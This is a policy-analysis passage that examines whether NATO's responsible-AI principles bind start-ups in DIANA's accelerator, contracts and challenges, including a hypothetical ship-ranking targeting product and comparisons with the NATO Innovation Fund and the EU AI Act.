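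## Whether the principles reach companies in DIANA's programme

On its public pages about selection and funding, DIANA does not ask companies to follow the six principles. A company may still encounter them in an unpublished agreement, in a buyer's contract, or when it looks for investment.

### From the call to the first contract

To enter NATO DIANA's 2027 call, a company needed a technology at readiness level 4 or above, which roughly means that it works in a laboratory. DIANA selects companies in three steps. Evaluators first score a short proposal on its fit with the challenge, validity, feasibility, coherence and dual-use potential. Companies that pass are then scored on a longer proposal, with added criteria such as novelty, military relevance, commercial viability and "DIANA suitability", which DIANA does not explain on the call's page. Finally, the remaining companies present to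 a panel, which applies the second step's criteria. An evaluator could mark down the drone software from the earlier example as unfeasible if it failed in snow, but no criterion covers who is responsible for its mistakes or whether its training data are biased.

In June 2026, NATO DIANA (2026) gave applicants a checklist of ten questions to answer before they submit. The questions cover the problem, the user, the evidence, the business and the path to adoption, but not responsible AI. A company could describe human oversight when explaining how its product would work in an operational context, but the checklist does not prompt it to do so.

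DIANA used to say more on the subject. In its *2024 DIANA Challenge Programme* (2024), it promised to be guided by "principles of responsible technology development and innovation". It also listed respect for privacy and human rights among the qualities a surveillance product "may" have. Neither passage named NATO's six principles or set a condition for selection.

Applicants must also accept terms and conditions, and selected companies sign a framework agreement. NATO DIANA's *FAQ* refers to "Terms and Conditions of Bidding" that contain the eligibility rules. Web searches turn up neither that document nor the framework agreement. Either could require companies to follow the principles, and the framework agreement would be the natural place for that requirement because every selected company signs it.

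DIANA used to give companies their first EUR 100,000 as a grant. According to DIRS's *What is DIANA?*, an undated page on a Belgian website, companies signed an Innovator Support Agreement, and DIANA could demand the money back if they misused it. DIANA now pays under a contract. "We are a contracting agency", its general counsel, Thomas McSorley, said in Innovation Origins' *DIANA aims to convert European innovations into military capability* (2025). He argued that a contract makes a start-up a NATO supplier from the first day. A contract also gives DIANA an obvious way to pass on the principles, because it can include them as conditions. Enforcing those conditions would be harder. Companies receive the full sum before the programme starts, according to NATO DIANA's *DIANA Accelerator Programme*, so DIANA has no later instalment to withhold.

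### Further funding and the Rapid Adoption Service

DIANA has more leverage after the first six months, when companies compete for a place in its Mission Track and up to EUR 300,000 more. In September 2026, DIANA announced that it had chosen 15 companies for the track (NATO DIANA, 2026). That year's cohort had 150. The track is for companies with "strong defence pull" and products that match the Allies' operational needs. Its public description again does not mention responsible AI.

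Companies can also win follow-on contracts through the Rapid Adoption Service. A country opts in, and DIANA awards a research or prototype contract on its behalf. If the prototype works, the country can move to production without another competition, as UK Defence Journal's *NATO DIANA awards first allied R&D contract to Scottish firm* explains. DIANA awarded the first research contract for an Ally in April 2026. Canada's defence research agency had asked it to find a company that could meet a Canadian need, and DIANA hired the British company HonuWorx to do an engineering study (NATO DIANA, 2026).

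The Rapid Adoption Service skips the second competition to save time. In an ordinary tender, a defence ministry could compare two products on how well they explain their outputs, or reject one with poor records. Under the service, it has to make such demands in the contract. The contract is where the principles can most clearly reach a company, because the buyer has committed to them and the company has to accept the buyer's terms to get paid. Defence contracts are seldom public, so it is hard to know whether buyers include such demands.

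### A challenge for Maven Smart System NATO

DIANA's 2026 challenge "Decision Superiority for NATO Warfighters" brings companies much closer to military operations than the annual call does. DIANA asked for software to add to platforms such as Maven Smart System NATO. Allied Command Operations uses this system, supplied by the US company Palantir, to plan and run operations. It combines satellite images, radar data, military reports and public information into a shared picture of events.

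The functions DIANA sought included identifying and ranking targets, assigning ships or aircraft to them, and supporting decisions to engage. NATO DIANA's *Decision Superiority for NATO warfighters* (2026), the full statement of the challenge, does not name the principles, but it includes a scenario in which people keep a role. Radar detects a small, fast drone near a civilian airport. The platform combines the radar data with coarse video, calculates a high probability that this is an enemy attack drone, and prompts for authorisation to neutralise it under the rules of engagement. Analysts in the scenario also check the source and reliability of data.

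The human authorisation fits the principle of responsibility and accountability, and the analysts' checks help with traceability. But both are part of an illustrative scenario, and DIANA did not require the product to include them. It also did not specify how high the probability must be, what the officer sees besides the prompt, or how long the officer has to decide. The scenario would therefore allow an officer to approve every prompt within two seconds without examining the video.

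The selection criteria were similar to those of the annual call but gave more weight to maturity and integration. Applicants needed a product at readiness level 7 or above, which usually means a prototype that has worked in an operational environment. NATO DIANA's *DIANA's Decision Superiority for NATO Warfighters Challenge* describes a six-month programme with no accelerator site. In the first two months, companies and NATO commands agree on use cases, and an "accreditation assessment" identifies the work needed to bring the product into NATO's systems. The companies then integrate their software into a simulated version of the platform and demonstrate it. Agreeing on use cases is a good first step towards meeting the reliability principle, though DIANA does not present it that way.

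The ten companies that DIANA chose in July each receive EUR 100,000 and are due to demonstrate their products by December (NATO DIANA, 2026). Biggs (2026) describes what they make in *NATO DIANA selects ten innovators for its decision superiority challenge*. Onebrief sells planning software, Hadean simulates large operations, Picogrid connects sensors and drones, and Grist Mill Exchange runs a marketplace for commercial data. Biggs doesn't describe any of the ten as making targeting products, although better data and connected sensors can also help with targeting.

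### Who would answer for a targeting product

Suppose an eleventh company had joined them, with software that ranks ships by how likely they are to attack an undersea cable and recommends which patrol vessel should intercept them. NATO has not published a division of duties for such a product, but the table shows a reasonable one. "Adoption" here means that Allied Command Operations (ACO) starts to use the software in real operations.

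| Principle | Before adoption | After adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | The start-up discloses what the software cannot distinguish; NATO's lawyers examine the planned use | The commander, and the Ally whose vessel acts |
| Responsibility and accountability | The start-up answers for its claims about the product; ACO decides who will approve recommendations | The officer who approves a recommendation, and the commander who set the procedure |
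| Explainability and traceability | The start-up records its data and versions and shows users why a ship ranks high | ACO keeps a log of decisions; the start-up documents each update |
| Reliability | The start-up and ACO define the use; the start-up tests the software for it | ACO arranges new tests when the software or its use changes |
| Governability | The start-up builds warnings and an off switch | ACO trains operators to notice faults and step in |
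| Bias mitigation | The start-up compares false alarms across types of ship and flags | ACO monitors false alarms; the start-up corrects them if its contract requires it |

The start-up does most of the work before NATO adopts a system, but the principles do not oblige it to do that work unless a contract requires it. After adoption, NATO is clearly responsible for the system, and its own commitments require a risk or impact assessment before deployment. By then, some problems may be expensive to fix. If the start-up never recorded which images it used for training, ACO cannot create that record afterwards. ACO could refuse the product or pay for a new version, but both options are unattractive when commanders already want the software.

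If an Ally's navy adopted the product instead, that Ally would replace ACO in the table and its own rules would apply. A NATO operation may involve both ACO and a national navy. For example, ACO's headquarters could recommend an interception that a Danish or Polish ship then carries out, and the ship's government would remain responsible for its crew's actions.

The boundary between a trial and adoption can also be unclear. When it launched the challenge, NATO DIANA (2026) said that it could follow a successful demonstration with prototyping contracts that allow "extended periods of usage and validation". If officers use a prototype to decide which real ships to intercept, the risks are those of deployment, even under a prototyping contract. The assessment should therefore come before that use begins, not when NATO buys the finished product.

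### When NATO's commitment begins

On a narrow reading of the strategy, the principles commit only the Allies and NATO, and apply to a company only when a buyer includes them in its contract. On a broad reading, they apply to a company from DIANA's first payment to it, because DIANA is a NATO body that funds development.

The wording of the strategy supports the narrow reading, since companies are not among those who "commit". NATO's 2022 Strategic Concept is similar. In NATO's summary, the Allies will cooperate with the private sector and will themselves commit to principles of responsible use. DIANA's funding terms also support the narrow reading. NATO DIANA's *How does DIANA provide funding to its innovators?* describes the EUR 100,000 as payment towards taking part in the programme, and the companies keep all their intellectual property. DIANA sets a problem, but the company brings its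 own product and may end up selling it only to civilian customers, so it would be hard to say that NATO "develops" every such product.

The broad reading relies on the principles applying throughout the AI life cycle, from design onwards. DIANA pays companies to "continue iterating" their products, which is development in the ordinary sense. A ministry that hired a contractor to write targeting software could hardly deny that it was developing AI. If NATO could avoid its commitment by funding a start-up instead of employing programmers, the commitment would cover very little of the AI its forces are likely to use.

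Under the broad reading, DIANA would have to ensure that the work it funds respects the principles, but even then the company would be bound only if DIANA passed that duty on by contract. The readings therefore differ mainly on when NATO has to act.

For the annual call, the narrow reading is better because DIANA funds many products at an early stage, perhaps before any NATO body has considered using them, and some contain no AI. In the Decision Superiority challenge, however, ACO helps to define how it might use each product and watches the demonstration to judge whether the product would help its operations. This is hard to distinguish from considering an application for deployment, which is enough for the principles to apply on the more natural reading of NATO's commitment. They therefore apply to NATO from the first workshops with the companies. DIANA should then have included the principles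 in the EUR 100,000 contracts. It may have done so, but the public documents do not show it.

### How the NATO Innovation Fund applies the principles

The NATO Innovation Fund's *NIF Responsible Investment Strategy* (June 2026) sets out how the Fund applies the principles to companies. Before investing, the Fund examines the product's strategic value, whether the technology can solve a critical defence problem, the company's leadership, possible harm to people, and whether the company, its business strategy and its technology follow NATO's principles. It then reviews responsible use every year and agrees on an action plan with the company.

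The Fund's policy sets no pass mark and does not specify what happens to a company that does badly against the principles, and outsiders cannot see individual assessments. But the policy names the principles, assigns the work of assessment and requires the check to be repeated as the product changes. DIANA does none of this in its public documents. A start-up that never had to discuss the principles at DIANA may therefore have to do so when it asks the Fund for investment.

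Part of the difference comes from how each body works. The Fund holds investments for years and can press for changes as an investor. European disclosure rules for sustainable finance also already require it to collect information about how its companies behave. DIANA's programme, by contrast, can end for a company after six months.

The best argument for DIANA to do the same is that companies can easily start keeping training records early but would find it hard to reconstruct them later. DIANA also has mentors and test centres that could help small companies with the work. Checking companies would not be a new kind of task for DIANA, since NATO said in 2022 that DIANA would carry out "business and technological due diligence" to reassure investors.

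There are serious arguments against it. A company at readiness level 4 may not know who will use its product or for what, so an evaluator could not judge whether the use is lawful or the testing adequate. The Fund acknowledges that early-stage companies may lack data, though it was writing about sustainability indicators. Spending two hours on each of the 3,680 submissions for 2026 would also take about four years of one person's working time. The EUR 100,000 has to cover travel and six months of development, so a thorough independent test could use up much of it.

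A superficial assessment could even do harm. DIANA tells applicants that it can help them get "the stamp of validation" that makes a product more credible to military users. If DIANA asked companies for a page on responsible AI but never checked what they wrote, a busy buyer might still treat a company's participation in the programme as evidence that its product is safe.

These are good reasons not to assess every applicant in detail, but they do not apply equally at every stage. DIANA could require selected companies that develop AI to state its intended use and keep records of their data. It could leave the full assessment until Mission Track, where spending a week on each of the 15 companies would take one person 15 weeks. In the Decision Superiority challenge, the assessment should come before the demonstration, because it is not too early to assess a company that offers mature software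 for use within months.

### Law that applies without the principles

Companies in the programme remain subject to their contracts and to ordinary law, including export controls and data protection. The EU's AI Act is the most obvious law that could impose some of the same requirements as the principles, but it exempts AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on the system's purpose, so a private company can benefit from it as well as an army.

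Many DIANA companies fall partly outside the exemption because they sell dual-use technology. If the invented start-up also sold its ship-ranking software to port authorities in the EU, the Act would cover the civilian product. Its obligations would depend on how the software was used, since the Act's strictest duties for permitted systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. A version made only for ACO would stay exempt, even though a mistake there could have worse consequences. The NATO Innovation Fund includes the Act in its yearly reviews, but DIANA's public selection criteria do not mention it.

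### The agreement with Ukraine

DIANA's memorandum with Ukraine, signed on 29 October 2026, could bring in companies and users from a country not covered by NATO's commitment to the principles. According to The Brussels Times' *NATO and Ukraine deepen tech ties, citing lessons from wartime innovation* (2026), DIANA will help Ukrainian companies deal with NATO requirements and find places to test their products. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine adds that joint projects will receive extra funding and that Ukraine's combat experience will inform DIANA's competitions. The ministry does not mention responsible AI or say that Ukrainian companies may now compete in DIANA's challenges. Under the rules of the Decision Superiority challenge, which predate the memorandum, a company had to have its main place of business in a NATO country and be controlled by nationals of NATO countries.

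If an Ally bought a Ukrainian targeting product, the Ally's commitment to NATO's principles would apply as it would to any other purchase. If Ukraine's forces used a product from a joint project, the principles would not bind them, and DIANA could impose conditions only through the project's funding terms. On the broad reading, DIANA would have to impose them because NATO would be funding the development.

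The agreement could also produce better evidence on reliability. Few test ranges can reproduce the jamming, weather and improvised tactics that Ukrainian products face every day. But results from the front might not carry over to Norway or Türkiye. Ukraine plans to share a technology catalogue with NATO countries, listing each product's readiness, test results and possible uses. A buyer would also need to know the conditions of each test, which the ministry's description of the catalogue does not mention.
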